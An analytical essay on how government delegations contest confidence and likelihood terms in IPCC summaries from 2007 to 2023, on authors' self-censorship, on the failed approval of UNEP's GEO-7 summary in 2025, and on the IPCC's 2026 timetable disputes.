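The chapter on Asia stated that the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if warming continued at its current rate. Nearly three years later, in January 2010, the IPCC admitted that this estimate was poorly substantiated and that the chapter had not met the panel's standards of evidence. India had been right to resist "disappearance", and the US had drawn attention to the issue in the full report that later embarrassed the panel.

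The meeting kept the error out of the summary, but the prediction stayed in the chapter even though the secretariat presented a list of corrections to the chapters on the last day. The admission was about a date, so it doesn't settle whether medium or high confidence was right for the summary's statement about melting and floods. It also doesn't show what India's motives were. But it does make it hard to assume that the authors' draft is correct and every weaker text is a concession to politics, because sometimes the delegation asking for less confidence has noticed a real problem.

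### A similar request in Paris

Two months before Brussels, at the Paris meeting of Working Group I, China and Saudi Arabia had made much the same request about the best-known finding of 2007. The draft stated that the rise in greenhouse gases from human activities had "very likely" caused most of the observed warming. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 January* (2007) records that the two countries suggested "likely" or "increasingly" very likely instead.

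Fourteen named countries opposed them, as did the authors. The US urged delegates not to redo the assessment, and Belgium reminded delegates that this was a summary "for" policymakers, not "by" them. Co-chair Susan Solomon and Australia pointed out that the rules allowed a footnote to record one country's disagreement. China asked for a mention of the uncertainty in models. The final text kept "very likely" and added a footnote stating that "consideration of remaining uncertainty is based on current methodologies". The footnote doesn't name any country or offer another term.

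Two governments tried to weaken this "very likely", although Scientific American's explanation of the IPCC process says governments could not have strengthened or weakened it. In the Bulletin's account, nobody answered them by citing a rule that reserves likelihood terms for the authors. The term survived because the authors refused to change it and many delegations opposed the change. The prospect of being named in a footnote may also have helped persuade the two objectors.

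The same two delegations got a harmless footnote in Paris and a deletion in Brussels, and the summaries do not show why. Timing could explain the difference, because the Paris argument took place on Thursday morning, with most of a working day left, whereas the Brussels argument ended after a night of negotiation. The Paris finding was also more prominent, so the difference could instead be because deleting its likelihood would have been far more conspicuous.

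Governments also deleted a comparison in Paris. The draft said that the warming effect of human activities was "likely" at least five times as large as that of changes in the sun. China and Saudi Arabia wanted this removed because, in their view, the confidence levels of the two estimates could not be compared. The UK, France, Germany, New Zealand and others wanted to keep it, and Japan asked why the authors had not written ten times. The best estimates were 1.6 and 0.12 watts per square metre, a ratio of about 13, and the authors explained that they had chosen five to allow for the error bars. A contact group failed to agree, and late on Thursday night Solomon proposed removing the comparison, which everyone accepted.

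Germany wanted an abrupt change in a major Atlantic current system to be called "unlikely" instead of "very unlikely", because many studies had left out meltwater from Greenland. The authors replied that they put the chance well below 1 in 10, the upper limit for "very unlikely", and the term stayed. The delegations also added a statement that human activities were "very likely" the cause of the observed increase in methane. The Bulletin does not record who asked for it or whether anyone resisted.

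The US also thought the draft was too strong in stating that satellite records suggested a global trend towards more intense tropical cyclones. It cited a consensus statement from a recent workshop of hurricane researchers, and the Netherlands and the Philippines agreed. The authors answered that the workshop statement had not been peer reviewed and had appeared six months after they submitted their report. The contact group looked at studies on both sides, found common ground on the North Atlantic, and limited the claim to that ocean. Here the delegations changed the finding itself, and the dispute appears from the account to have been about evidence throughout.

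### "Unequivocally" in 2021

Some of the most important words in IPCC summaries are on neither the confidence scale nor the likelihood scale. In Madrid in 1995, delegates argued at length over how to describe the human influence on climate before settling on "discernible". The IPCC had no common scale of confidence then, so the adjective had to convey much of what a graded term would convey now.

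About 300 Working Group I delegates met online over 11 days in summer 2021, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26 July* (2021) covers their discussion of the summary paragraph by paragraph. The draft headline stated that "human influence has warmed the climate system". Luxembourg wanted it to say that human influence had "unequivocally" caused the warming. The Netherlands, France, the UK, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Jamaica and Ireland were among those in favour, while Saudi Arabia, China and India were against.

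The authors proposed "it is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the climate system". After further discussion, "the climate system" became "the atmosphere, ocean, and land", the parts that people have unequivocally warmed. Saudi Arabia still objected to "unequivocally", and India argued that confidence in human influence differed among the three. Co-chair Valérie Masson-Delmotte replied that the sentence was a statement of fact, and the authors agreed. Saudi Arabia eventually accepted the sentence with a small editorial change.

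Governments had asked for more certainty and got it, but the change is smaller than it looks. The draft had no qualifier, so under the IPCC's guidance it was already a statement of fact. "Unequivocally" added emphasis and made the sentence harder to misread as cautious. In exchange for the word, the delegations accepted a narrower claim, which covers three named parts of the climate system instead of the whole.

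A paragraph later, the draft attributed the increase in greenhouse gas concentrations "overwhelmingly" to human activities. Delegates questioned that word and asked for a number, and the meeting agreed on "unequivocally" here too. "Overwhelmingly" suggests a share of the increase, while "unequivocally" describes how sure the authors are.

A similar confusion arose over "main" and "dominant". The Netherlands wanted to call greenhouse gases the "dominant" rather than the "main" driver of warming in the lower atmosphere. Saudi Arabia preferred "main", arguing that "dominant" was not calibrated language and that "more than 50%" corresponded to "likely" rather than "very likely". But the 50% was a share of the warming, whereas "likely" describes the probability that a statement is true. Scientists can be nearly certain that a driver caused just over half of a change. The authors kept "main" and,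 after a later request from Norway and Saudi Arabia, agreed to define it in footnotes.

The authors also rejected requests for stronger wording. The Netherlands and Germany wanted "dominant" for the role of carbon dioxide in making the oceans more acidic, and India wanted to call human influence the "sole" driver of rising sea levels instead of "very likely the main driver". Germany asked twice why a finding was only "virtually certain" when it could be a statement of fact. One finding was that land would continue to warm more than the ocean surface. The authors explained that they could not state this as fact because natural variability could hide the difference for a time. The other finding concerned sea level, and it also remained "virtually certain".

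Delegations raised the same objection about "will" and "projected to" in two findings and got different answers. Saudi Arabia wanted "projected to" in a paragraph on future temperatures. The authors refused, because their assessment rested on observations and other evidence as well as model projections. When the US and India later asked for "projected to" in a statement about how much carbon dioxide land and oceans would absorb, the meeting made the change. Masson-Delmotte said the convention was to use "projected" for results from several models and "will" for results from several kinds of evidence. The meeting applied that convention in both cases, regardless of who asked, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

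Delegations sometimes asked for a more precise claim or an extra confidence term. Several found a statement about changes in plant life on land too vague for a high-confidence finding. The authors replaced it with an estimate that the growing season in much of the Northern Hemisphere had lengthened by up to two days per decade. Saudi Arabia and Luxembourg disagreed about the headline, but both prompted the authors to add "high confidence" to the finding that the climate system was heating up faster.

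Governments also disagreed about whether the summary should include low-confidence findings. India and Saudi Arabia questioned the inclusion, but not the rating, of a low-confidence projection that 5°C of warming would eventually raise sea levels by about 19 to 22 metres. Germany replied that policymakers needed the information, and the authors added that it mattered particularly to some countries. Saudi Arabia had asked the same about a low-confidence statement on tropical cyclones. Both findings stayed. A similar dispute arose in Brussels in 2007, when the US, Saudi Arabia, China and India wanted only high-confidence entries in a table of impacts. An author replied that risk is probability times impact, so a damaging outcome can belong in the table even at medium confidence.

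### Who answers for the terms: 2018 and 2023

In March 2023 the IPCC met in Interlaken, Switzerland, to approve the summary of its Synthesis Report. Ecuador questioned the "high confidence" on a sentence about rapid warming over the last 50 years, and India wanted the sentence deleted. The chair, Hoesung Lee, reminded them that confidence terms were the authors' responsibility. After Saudi Arabia had one phrase changed to match an earlier report, the delegations approved the sentence with "high confidence" unchanged.

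Other challenges in Interlaken ended similarly. Saudi Arabia asked where the high confidence in a statement about abrupt and irreversible changes came from, and an author traced it to high-confidence statements in two earlier reports. India noticed that a sentence about countries' net-zero pledges had no confidence level. An author replied that leaving it out followed the guidance on uncertainty, and the sentence passed.

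India also questioned the "very high confidence" attached to a finding on mental health. The authors confirmed the level but at first declined to add that the finding applied only to the regions they had assessed, because it would make the sentence too complicated. A few days later they put that limit in a footnote, which made the claim more accurate without changing the confidence term.

In its closing analysis, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin says the authors "hold the pen" and concludes that governments could not change the authors' findings. The episodes above fit that conclusion, but Interlaken was an easy test of it. Much of the text came word for word from summaries that governments had already approved, so a delegation that objected to a term was often disputing wording it had itself accepted. The meeting also ran 49 hours over schedule, and the few delegates left on the last day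 agreed informally not to change the text unless absolutely necessary.

The chair also tried recording objections and moving on, but this was less effective. When Brazil wanted a paragraph on transport to recognise biofuels, Lee asked it to accept the text and have its comment in the minutes. Brazil called that insufficient, and the authors added a sentence on biofuels. Governments also dislike having their dissent recorded in footnotes. AFP's *S. Arabia backs down from blocking UN climate report* (2018) quotes Jonathan Lynn, then the IPCC's head of communications, as saying that few governments would accept their name "on the bottom of the page with an asterisk" and that "We do everything we can to avoid it", so an objector can expect a long search for other wording first.

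Lynn was speaking around the time of the October 2018 session in Incheon, South Korea. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–6 October 2018* (2018) records that all three working groups met jointly there to approve a report on 1.5°C of warming. One Saudi objection from that session concerned the report's mandate rather than confidence. After the summary's adoption, Third World Network, an advocacy organisation that follows the climate talks, reported that Saudi Arabia expressed substantial disagreement with the mention of countries' national climate pledges. It considered them outside the mandate, so more evidence about the pledges would not have met the objection.

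Governments can also object to a sentence on mandate grounds without disputing its graded term. In the 2021 draft, warming was "extremely likely" to stay below 2°C in the scenario with the lowest emissions. China, Saudi Arabia and India objected to the description of that scenario's emissions path, which they saw as prescribing policy. The authors moved the description to a footnote. In the approved text, warming is "extremely unlikely" to exceed 2°C in that scenario, which is equivalent to the draft wording.

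### The outcomes side by side

The table sorts the main cases by what happened to the wording. The last column gives the reasons delegations stated, which may not have been their only ones.

| Outcome | Finding and session | What happened | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Human cause of warming, Paris 2007 | "Very likely" stayed, with a footnote on methods | Evidence, in general terms |
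| Kept | Abrupt change in Atlantic currents, Paris 2007 | "Very unlikely" stayed | Evidence: missing meltwater |
| Kept | Land and ocean warming, 2021 | "Virtually certain" stayed | Evidence: why not a fact? |
| Kept | Sea level at 5°C, 2021 | Low-confidence finding stayed | Relevance |
| Kept | Warming over 50 years, 2023 | "High confidence" stayed | Not recorded |
| Kept | Mental health, 2023 | "Very high confidence" stayed, with a footnote on regions | Evidence: regions covered |
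| Lowered | Marine and freshwater life, Brussels 2007 | "Very high" became "high" | Evidence: weaker examples |
| Lowered | Himalayan glaciers, Brussels 2007 | High became medium in the approved text | Evidence, partly unrecorded |
| Raised | Headline on human influence, 2021 | "Unequivocally" added | Clearer statement of fact |
| Raised | Rate of heating, 2021 | "High confidence" added | Not recorded |
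| Raised | Cause of methane increase, Paris 2007 | "Very likely" statement added | Not recorded |
| Removed | Natural systems, Brussels 2007 | Confidence term deleted | Evidence, argument unrecorded |
| Removed | Human and solar effects, Paris 2007 | Whole comparison deleted | Evidence: comparability |
| Removed | Millennium Development Goals, Brussels 2007 | Likelihood became "could" | Evidence, in general terms |
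| Reworded | Rivers and lakes, Brussels 2007 | "Emerging evidence" joined "high confidence" | Not recorded |
| Reworded | Data series, Brussels 2007 | "More than 90%" became "more than 89%" | Evidence: a count |
| Reworded | Extinction, Brussels 2007 | "Likely" stayed, claim narrowed | Evidence: species studied |
| Reworded | Tropical cyclones, Paris 2007 | Global trend became a regional one | Evidence: conflicting studies |
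| Reworded | Carbon absorbed by land and oceans, 2021 | "Will" became "projected to" | Evidence: models only |

These are the disputes the Bulletin's writers chose to report, so the number of rows under each outcome doesn't show how often that outcome occurs. The grounds column is more informative. When a delegation raised a specific problem, such as weaker examples or a narrow set of species, the authors could check it, and the wording usually changed if the objection was sound and stayed if they could answer it. The clearest exception is the solar comparison, which was deleted even though the authors had an answer.

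General doubts are harder to deal with because an author can't refute a claim that some unnamed scientists disagree. A delegation with a political reason for wanting a weaker term also has every incentive to phrase its objection as a scientific question. But delegations with a political interest can also raise valid objections. China and Saudi Arabia have an obvious interest in softer findings, yet China's point about marine life was fair whatever its motive. The Bulletin records what delegations said in the room, which is poor evidence of the instructions they had brought from home.

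The two cases of a lowered confidence rating both come from Brussels. The Bulletin's summaries of the 2021 and 2023 sessions contain no clear case in which a delegation got a confidence or likelihood term lowered against the authors' judgement. The chairs had become firmer about who decided these terms, and the authors had better guidance to cite, which may help explain the difference. But the 2021 session dealt with physical science, where the evidence is strongest, and the 2023 session mostly repeated approved text. And if a delegation did win a weaker term in a huddle, the sentence would have returned to the plenary as agreed text and passed without comment.

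## What participants and observers say happens

Meeting records contain little about why delegations wanted a different term. People who attended have written more openly about motives, but they disagree. John Houghton, a former co-chair of Working Group I, wrote in 2007 that "no changes were made" to the summaries "for political or ideological reasons". De Pryck quotes this as an example of how the IPCC's leaders long described approval. But Robert Stavins, a coordinating lead author of the 2014 report on mitigation, was surprised that governments sometimes insisted on changes on "purely political, as opposed to scientific bases", as quoted by Carbon Brief.

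The co-chair and Stavins may both have honestly described what they saw. Delegations have to object on grounds that the meeting accepts, such as clarity, accuracy, balance or consistency with the procedures, so they usually present political requests on those grounds. A co-chair who judged each change by its stated grounds could conclude that none was political. Stavins negotiated in a contact group, where delegates speak more freely, and wrote that they "worked to suppress text that might jeopardize their negotiating stances". *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes 2024) quotes this remark and draws on interviews, observation of approval sessions and the Bulletin's summaries.

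Houghton and Stavins also had their own work to defend. Houghton had helped to run the process he was vouching for, and his working group dealt with physical science, where national interests are usually less directly at stake. Stavins was responsible for the section on international cooperation, which lost about two-thirds of its words. He explained in a follow-up post, Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, that governments had cut passages because they conflicted with national positions, and that governments had not questioned the science. His experience is therefore good evidence that governments delete findings for political reasons, but it is little help in understanding how they treat confidence terms.

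### Field on the pressure in Brussels

In describing the 2007 session to DeSmogBlog, Chris Field distinguished between kinds of government pressure. He said US officials had checked closely whether the science supported each point, which he thought appropriate even though the authors lost a few strong statements as a result. Other governments wanted the statements to be as hard-hitting as possible, but Field knew of no case in which they had added anything new to the text. He called the attempts by China and Saudi Arabia to edit judgements of likelihood unjustified.

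By Field's standard, a government could ask for a weaker sentence as long as the request was about the evidence. He could complain about the changes and still judge the final report true to the science, since a sentence can lose its confidence term and still be true. Field gave this account within weeks of the meeting, when his memory was fresh, but he had helped write the report and had reason to defend it. DeSmogBlog wanted to show that politicians had softened the text, so it probably didn't exaggerate his praise of the report.

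Other accounts from the same month already differed. The Mail & Guardian's *Scientists feel the heat over watered-down report* (2007) reports that the dispute over confidence in the finding on natural systems ended in "a compromise". In the Bulletin's account, the delegations deleted the term and the authors asked for a formal protest. Newspapers reported that a lead author had walked out over the weakened statement, but Hughes notes that accounts of this differ. Coleen Vogel, a South African author of the report, told the Mail & Guardian that some scientists felt the meeting had watered down their messages. She was less worried because the chapters still contained "the meat of what we were saying".

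### When authors hold their ground

The philosopher John Broome, an author of the 2014 mitigation report, attended its approval in Berlin. His section of the summary, which included material on ethics, spent three and a half days in a contact group, where one page grew to three. Broome recounts in *A philosopher at the IPCC* (2014) that developed and developing countries could not agree whether to mention a right to development. One delegate privately advised the authors to stay close to his version, because his delegation was about to have the whole section deleted.

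The authors replied, also in private, that they would then no longer be authors of the summary and could tell the press what they liked. They added that the deletion would be embarrassing, since the IPCC had emphasized that its report included ethics. According to Broome, this "seemed to calm the delegates". Governments negotiated behind the scenes the next day, the contact group accepted a text that evening, and the plenary passed it in a few minutes.

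De Pryck quotes a later, more dramatic version in which the authors threatened to resign, which "made the delegates suddenly more cooperative", and shuttle diplomacy produced an agreement the next day. De Pryck places this at the approval of the Synthesis Report, later in 2014. The two versions may describe separate episodes, but their similarities suggest that there was only one, and Broome published the first version before the Synthesis Report meeting. If so, Broome first described a reminder that the authors would lose their authorship, and later described it as a threat to resign. The earlier version is probably more accurate, and in it the negotiations between governments may have mattered as much as the authors' warning.

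Broome also describes a dispute that the authors lost. On the last night in Berlin, a group of countries led by Saudi Arabia insisted on deleting the figures that sorted countries by income and all references to them. Broome thought the authors might have saved the figures if they had jointly threatened to withdraw their names. But it was 4.30 in the morning, they were scattered around the hall, and some were half asleep. Although the authors could keep false statements out of the summary, they could not stop governments from deleting true ones. Broome called the result censorship, but he also wrote that the summary contained nothing the authors had not approved.

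Neither dispute was about a confidence term. Authors are probably less willing to threaten to leave over one word than over a whole section, and colleagues whose own sections are safe have less reason to join them.

De Pryck describes IPCC approval as much arguing, a great deal of compromising and some bargaining, based on observing plenaries between 2014 and 2022, participants' accounts and earlier research. These affect confidence terms differently. If an author changes "very high" to "high" because a delegate has found a weak example, the new term still reflects the evidence. If the two sides settle on "high" because it lies between what each wanted, or a delegation accepts it in return for a concession on another sentence, it reflects the evidence only by luck.

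De Pryck's description covers approval as a whole, so it does not show how often graded terms change in each of these ways. But the chapter does list what affects the outcome of a dispute:

- how controversial the sentence is, and whether the knowledge behind it is quantitative or qualitative
- how strong the arguments are
- what scientific and political resources the delegations on each side have
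- how skilled the authors, delegates and chair are at arguing

Only some of these relate to evidence. A likelihood based on model runs should be easier to defend than a team's judgement that its confidence is high, because the authors can show where the number came from. But governments could also treat two equally well-supported terms differently because one had a more persuasive author defending it on the podium or a more powerful government opposing it.

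### Which governments can object

Consensus gives every delegation the same right to object, but many are too small to use it. Hughes counted delegates at the sessions that approved the synthesis reports. Of the 177 countries that attended at least one, 104 sent a single delegate, and only 31 sent more than two on average. One person cannot follow several contact groups at once or stay alert through an all-night session.

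Some governments also prepare less than others. Of the 19 developing countries and economies in transition that answered an IPCC survey, six had not reviewed any drafts from the third or fourth assessment. Delegations often receive the final draft only a day before the session, and sometimes an hour before. Chairs time its release carefully, because governments with more time could develop stronger positions against the text. A late draft is probably hardest on delegations that have no experts at home to consult.

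Hughes estimates that about 30 of the 100 or so governments at a typical session take an active part. In the Bulletin's summaries of the three working group sessions of 2021 and 2022, the EU and its members made 24% of the interventions, India 15%, Saudi Arabia 11% and the US 9%. Delegation size alone doesn't explain these differences, since Japan sends the largest delegations, with about 15 people on average, but spoke far less than India, whose delegations have averaged fewer than three. Long experience also helps, because a delegate who remembers how the panel settled a similar dispute can offer wording that others will accept.

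A sentence can pass without objection because the delegate who would have objected was in another room. Counting objections also makes the objector seem more isolated than it is. Hughes points out that other countries with deep interests in fossil fuels can leave the objecting to Saudi Arabia, which then loses goodwill.

According to Hughes, Saudi Arabia has questioned the confidence levels of findings since the first report in 1990, but has recently turned to wording about cutting emissions. At the 2022 session on mitigation, it asked at least seven times for the word "unabated", which would limit statements to uncaptured emissions. The subject of the meeting may partly explain the shift, because Saudi delegates were still asking repeatedly about certainty at the session on physical science a year earlier.

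### Demands for calibrated language

O'Reilly focuses on that 2021 session and reads the Saudi requests as a tactic. In this account, the delegation repeatedly asked for calibrated terms or numbers, and regularly urged the meeting to delete statements that the authors could not quantify or at least clarify. These requests slowed the approval and cast doubt on findings that don't fit the scales. O'Reilly contrasts the Saudi requests with Germany's requests for plain statements of fact without calibrated terms.

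The delays were real, but the motive for them is harder to establish. O'Reilly's examples come from the Bulletin's summary, and a delegation that sincerely wanted precise wording might have asked many of the same questions. The best evidence that the delays were a tactic is how persistent and predictable the requests were. They largely failed if they were meant to lower confidence levels, since the record of the session contains no clear case of a weakened term, but they may have worked better as a way to use up time.

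O'Reilly also suggests that IPCC reports increasingly use confidence terms partly because authors expect government delegates to ask for them. If so, the approval process would affect the terms long before the meeting starts.

### What authors leave out beforehand

Authors know which governments will object to what, and they can act on that knowledge while writing. Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both?*, studied how authors chose their terms in three special reports published in 2018 and 2019. Janzwood counted the terms in each report and interviewed 14 people, most of them lead authors of two of the reports. The interviews came after governments had approved the summaries, so the authors already knew how the meetings had gone.

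Most interviewees used the official grid of evidence and agreement to choose confidence terms. Two thought a term also meant that the authors personally stood behind the finding. Some teams wrote their text first and added terms once they had a better idea of which findings would move up into the chapter's own summary. Authors also often merged several findings into a broader one and gave it a single new term. The grid leaves room for judgement here, and expectations about governments could influence that judgement without anybody noticing. But the interviewees mostly blamed lack of time for untidy use of the terms.

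Authors were more open about deciding which findings to include. One said the team wanted only its most robust messages in the summary because the text had to go through government approval. Otherwise, governments could "rightly ask" why the team was telling them about things it had low confidence in. Another said space was too precious for such findings, and anyone who wanted to include one had to defend it vigorously.

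The counts fit these accounts. Terms expressing low certainty are fairly common in the main text of the chapters but almost absent from the chapters' summaries and the Summary for Policymakers. Governments don't edit the chapters' summaries, so the chapter authors must have done much of this filtering themselves.

The authors Janzwood quotes expected governments to call weak findings irrelevant, and they seem to have thought this a fair objection. O'Reilly concludes from these interviews that authors decide in advance that some matters are too politically contentious to survive approval, which is more than the interviews show. De Pryck does report that authors and Bureau members look for sentences that would cross a government's "red line", and that this can lead to self-censorship, though some decide to fight for such sentences in the plenary instead.

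Nobody has shown how often self-censorship happens. Authors may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they dropped a sound finding because they feared a government's reaction. Also, only two of Janzwood's interviewees had worked on a Working Group I report. O'Reilly, Vardy and colleagues had a better chance of seeing such decisions as authors made them. Over five years, they attended twelve lead author meetings and conducted more than 200 interviews for *Inside the IPCC*.

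Comparing drafts cannot reveal the choices authors make because they expect governments to object. If authors leave a finding out of the first draft, it is missing from every later version. If they write "medium confidence" because they don't expect the plenary to accept "high", the term will look stable from draft to approval. Meeting records don't reveal these choices either, since delegates can't dispute a sentence that isn't there. Janzwood's interviewees said delegates rarely dwell on particular uncertainty terms in approval meetings. That could mean governments mostly leave the terms alone, or that authors have already removed the ones likely to draw objections.

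Comparing the summary with the chapters shows which findings were left out, but not why. The omissions make the summary sound more certain than the chapters and leave readers with less information about poorly understood risks, some of which may be severe.

Vague drafting can also help a text through approval. On the team that drafted the 2014 mitigation summary, Broome and the economists wanted short, exact sentences, while others preferred long ones full of caveats. In *Philosophy protects the climate*, Broome (2025) admits that he later saw the benefit of the vaguer style, because it gave governments "less to disagree with". He does not say that his colleagues wrote this way for that purpose. In 2014 he had blamed the approval meeting for making the text vaguer, but his later account suggests that some of the vagueness was already in the draft.

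### The case for approval

Several people who complain about approval also think it improves the text. Many government reviewers have taken part in the climate negotiations, and Hughes finds that they quickly notice when authors have misunderstood or misdescribed the negotiations. De Pryck writes that delegates sometimes provide a "much needed" reality check on abstract statements. India and the US provided one in Brussels over the Himalayan glaciers.

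Approval also gives a say to governments whose scientists did little of the writing. For the summaries of the fifth and sixth assessments, 60% of the drafting authors came from 14 countries, and about a third came from the US, Germany and the UK. Caribbean states became much more active in the approval sessions of the sixth assessment, where they frequently spoke in support of the authors.

The main political argument for approval is that it makes governments co-owners of the findings. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had approved the 2007 report and "therefore have full ownership of its contents". De Pryck says governments are generally expected not to dispute an approved statement in other international negotiations. Campaigners have also used the summaries as evidence in court.

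One sentence in the 2014 mitigation summary says that economists should adjust monetary measures of benefit and harm because money is worth more to poor people than to rich people. When the US Environmental Protection Agency later estimated the harm done by carbon emissions without this adjustment, Broome wrote that the agency had failed to honour "a national commitment".

This probably claims too much, because agreeing that a summary is consistent with the full report is much weaker than promising to follow it. The agency's decision also shows how easily part of a government can ignore a sentence its delegation approved. Broome also has a personal interest. The University of Oxford presents governments' agreement to that sentence as one of his achievements in *The ethics of climate change*, a submission to the UK's national research assessment.

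A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. Governments can still disown a finding they approved, as some later tried to do, but they have to explain why they accepted it. They have to answer only for the wording they approved. Other countries can remind China and Saudi Arabia that they accepted the 2007 finding on natural systems, but can't hold either government to the deleted "very high confidence".

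## What happened when governments withheld or disowned approval

A government that dislikes a finding can withhold approval from the whole summary instead of bargaining over the wording, as several did at a UN meeting in October 2025. It can also approve the summary and then deny that approval meant agreement, as the United States did in 2018. Whether the experts give way on a term may depend on what happens to their text if there is no agreement.

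### The failed summary of 2025

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes its main assessment, the Global Environment Outlook, about every five years. The first six editions, beginning in 1997, each came with a Summary for Policymakers that governments negotiated line by line and approved by consensus, much like an IPCC summary. According to UNEP's *An Ambitious Roadmap to a Green and Prosperous Future*, 287 experts from 82 countries contributed to the seventh edition, GEO-7. Governments commented on drafts of its summary in two rounds, then met in Nairobi in late October 2025 to approve it. After five days they had not agreed, which UNEP said had never happened before.

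According to eNCA's *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report*, an AFP story based partly on minutes of the meeting, Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels. Other countries objected to wording on gender, conflict and environmentally harmful subsidies. A news report on Witness Radio's site also lists Iran, Russia, Turkey and Argentina among the objectors, and plastics and eating less meat among the disputed subjects. In a statement for 28 countries, the UK complained of "diversion attempts".

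Robert Watson, one of the four co-chairs of GEO-7 and a former chair of the IPCC, told BBC News that the United States stayed away until the very end, then joined by teleconference to say that it could not agree with most of the report (reposted by Kapital FM). Inger Andersen, UNEP's executive director, similarly told AFP that the US "was quite quiet and only spoke at the very end". Watson said a few countries had "hijacked the process", while Andersen defended their right to dissent. The difference in tone isn't surprising, since Watson had spent years on the report and Andersen answers to the governments concerned.

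Authors can do little to resolve an objection to most of a report. When China questioned the rating for marine life in Brussels in 2007, the authors could look at the examples and lower the rating, but no change of that size would have met the American objection. There is also no dispute over a confidence term in these accounts. The governments objected to what the authors recommended and to the subjects they covered.

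In January 2019, delegates from 95 countries reached consensus on the previous edition's summary in four days, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary Report of the Intergovernmental Meeting on the Sixth Global Environment Outlook* (2019). By 2025, both the politics and the report had changed. Henri Rueff, a coordinating lead author of GEO-7, told Allheilig in *We need stronger international cooperation, not less* that earlier editions mainly documented environmental problems, whereas GEO-7 concentrates on solutions. Governments probably have more reason to fight over advice to change their energy and food systems than over measurements of damage.

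### What UNEP published instead

The BBC, as quoted in Power Shift Africa's *EXPOSED*, said the scientists refused to "water down or change their findings". On 9 December 2025 UNEP released the full report of more than 1,200 pages. It replaced the Summary for Policymakers with an Executive Summary, *Global Environment Outlook 7* (2025), which did not need governments' approval.

The report still covers subjects that had divided the meeting. It calls for phasing out and repurposing about $1.5 trillion a year in harmful subsidies for energy, food and mining. It also describes armed conflict as an important environmental threat in Eastern Europe and recommends gender-inclusive food policies for Latin America and the Caribbean.

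GEO-7 also kept graded confidence terms, using its own scale, whose four main terms are "inconclusive", "unresolved", "established but incomplete" and "well established". Its authors choose among them much as IPCC authors do. In the section on Eastern Europe, they write that promoting plant-based diets "can reduce the pressure on the environment (well established)". Diet was one of the disputed subjects, and no government had to accept this strong rating.

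The opening pages of key messages contain no confidence terms, even for the statement that a million species are threatened with extinction. Governments had no final say over this text, unlike an IPCC summary, where a reader might suspect that delegations had removed the terms. Their absence here is therefore weak evidence of political pressure unless an earlier draft included them. Comparing the Executive Summary with the draft that delegates discussed in Nairobi would show whether the authors changed any terms after the meeting failed.

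UNEP included disclaimers that the views are those of the authors and do not necessarily reflect its own, and that it takes no responsibility for the accuracy or completeness of the Executive Summary. Some of this is probably standard wording, but it is far from the ownership that Pachauri claimed for the 2007 IPCC report.

### How the UN Environment Assembly treated the report

UNEP launched GEO-7 at the UN Environment Assembly, where all 193 UN member states set environmental policy. A draft decision about the next Assembly's agenda mentioned the report. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025), several delegations objected to the mention because governments had not approved the report's summary, while others thought the mention would draw policymakers' attention to GEO-7. The delegates deleted the mention. The Bulletin's introduction places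 the deletion in a different decision, on UNEP's strategy for 2026–2029, so there may have been two deletions.

Ministers welcomed the launch of GEO-7 in their closing declaration. Iran maintained a reservation about the report, and the United States dissociated itself from the declaration and from every decision and resolution. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported on the last day that this was the only statement the US made during the Assembly. Switzerland, speaking for 58 states, regretted the challenges to science during the preparation of GEO-7 and its summary.

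Publishing without approval therefore had drawbacks. Rueff thinks findings carry less weight without governments' endorsement, and delegates in December had similar worries about whether anyone would act on them. The deleted reference also shows how an objector can gain twice, first by blocking a summary and later by arguing that other bodies shouldn't cite the report because nobody approved its summary. The Bulletin doesn't name the delegations that used this argument, so it's unclear whether any of them had helped block the summary in October.

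### Approving a summary and then disowning it

The United States let the summary of the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming pass in Incheon, then asked the IPCC to include a statement in the meeting report that approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement of all of the findings". At the UN climate conference that December, the US, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed "welcoming" the report. De Pryck attributes their opposition to concern that others could use the report to call for more stringent action.

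Neither step changed a confidence term, because the delegations had already settled the text. A government that can disown a summary later has less need to push for weaker terms during approval, so this option may protect the experts' wording. But if a state can approve a finding in October and oppose welcoming it in December, other governments can't take approval as a promise to stand by the finding.

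The statement appears only in the meeting report, and governments now dispute even these reports. When the IPCC met in Bangkok in March 2026, governments failed to approve the reports of their three previous sessions, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026). Many European countries and Panama wanted the reports to name the countries that had spoken and to count the speakers on each side. Saudi Arabia opposed this. If governments must agree on a meeting report before it is approved, they can't rely on it to record their disagreements.

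### The IPCC in 2026

Approval sessions for the IPCC's seventh assessment are due to begin in 2027, so in 2026 governments argued about dates, money and procedure instead of findings. In Bangkok they could not agree on whether to review the panel's procedures, and put the question off to future sessions.

The longest dispute is about when to publish the three working group reports. One group of developed and developing countries wants all three in 2028, in time for the second global stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends that year. China, India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among those that want a slower schedule, arguing that developing countries need more time to review and approve the reports. The concern is reasonable, since many governments send a single delegate and review no drafts. But many small island and least developed countries, whose delegations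 have the same problem, support the faster schedule.

At the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa, governments narrowed seven proposals to four, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
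| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Options 1 and 4 would deliver all three reports in 2028. But the technical phase of the stocktake ends that June, so only the physical science report would be ready for it under any option.

They agreed on none of these. It was the sixth session in a row to end without a timetable, and the chair, Jim Skea, suspended it. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that when the session resumed online in December, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but deferred the timetable again. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), published a few days later, describes the budget as only partial.

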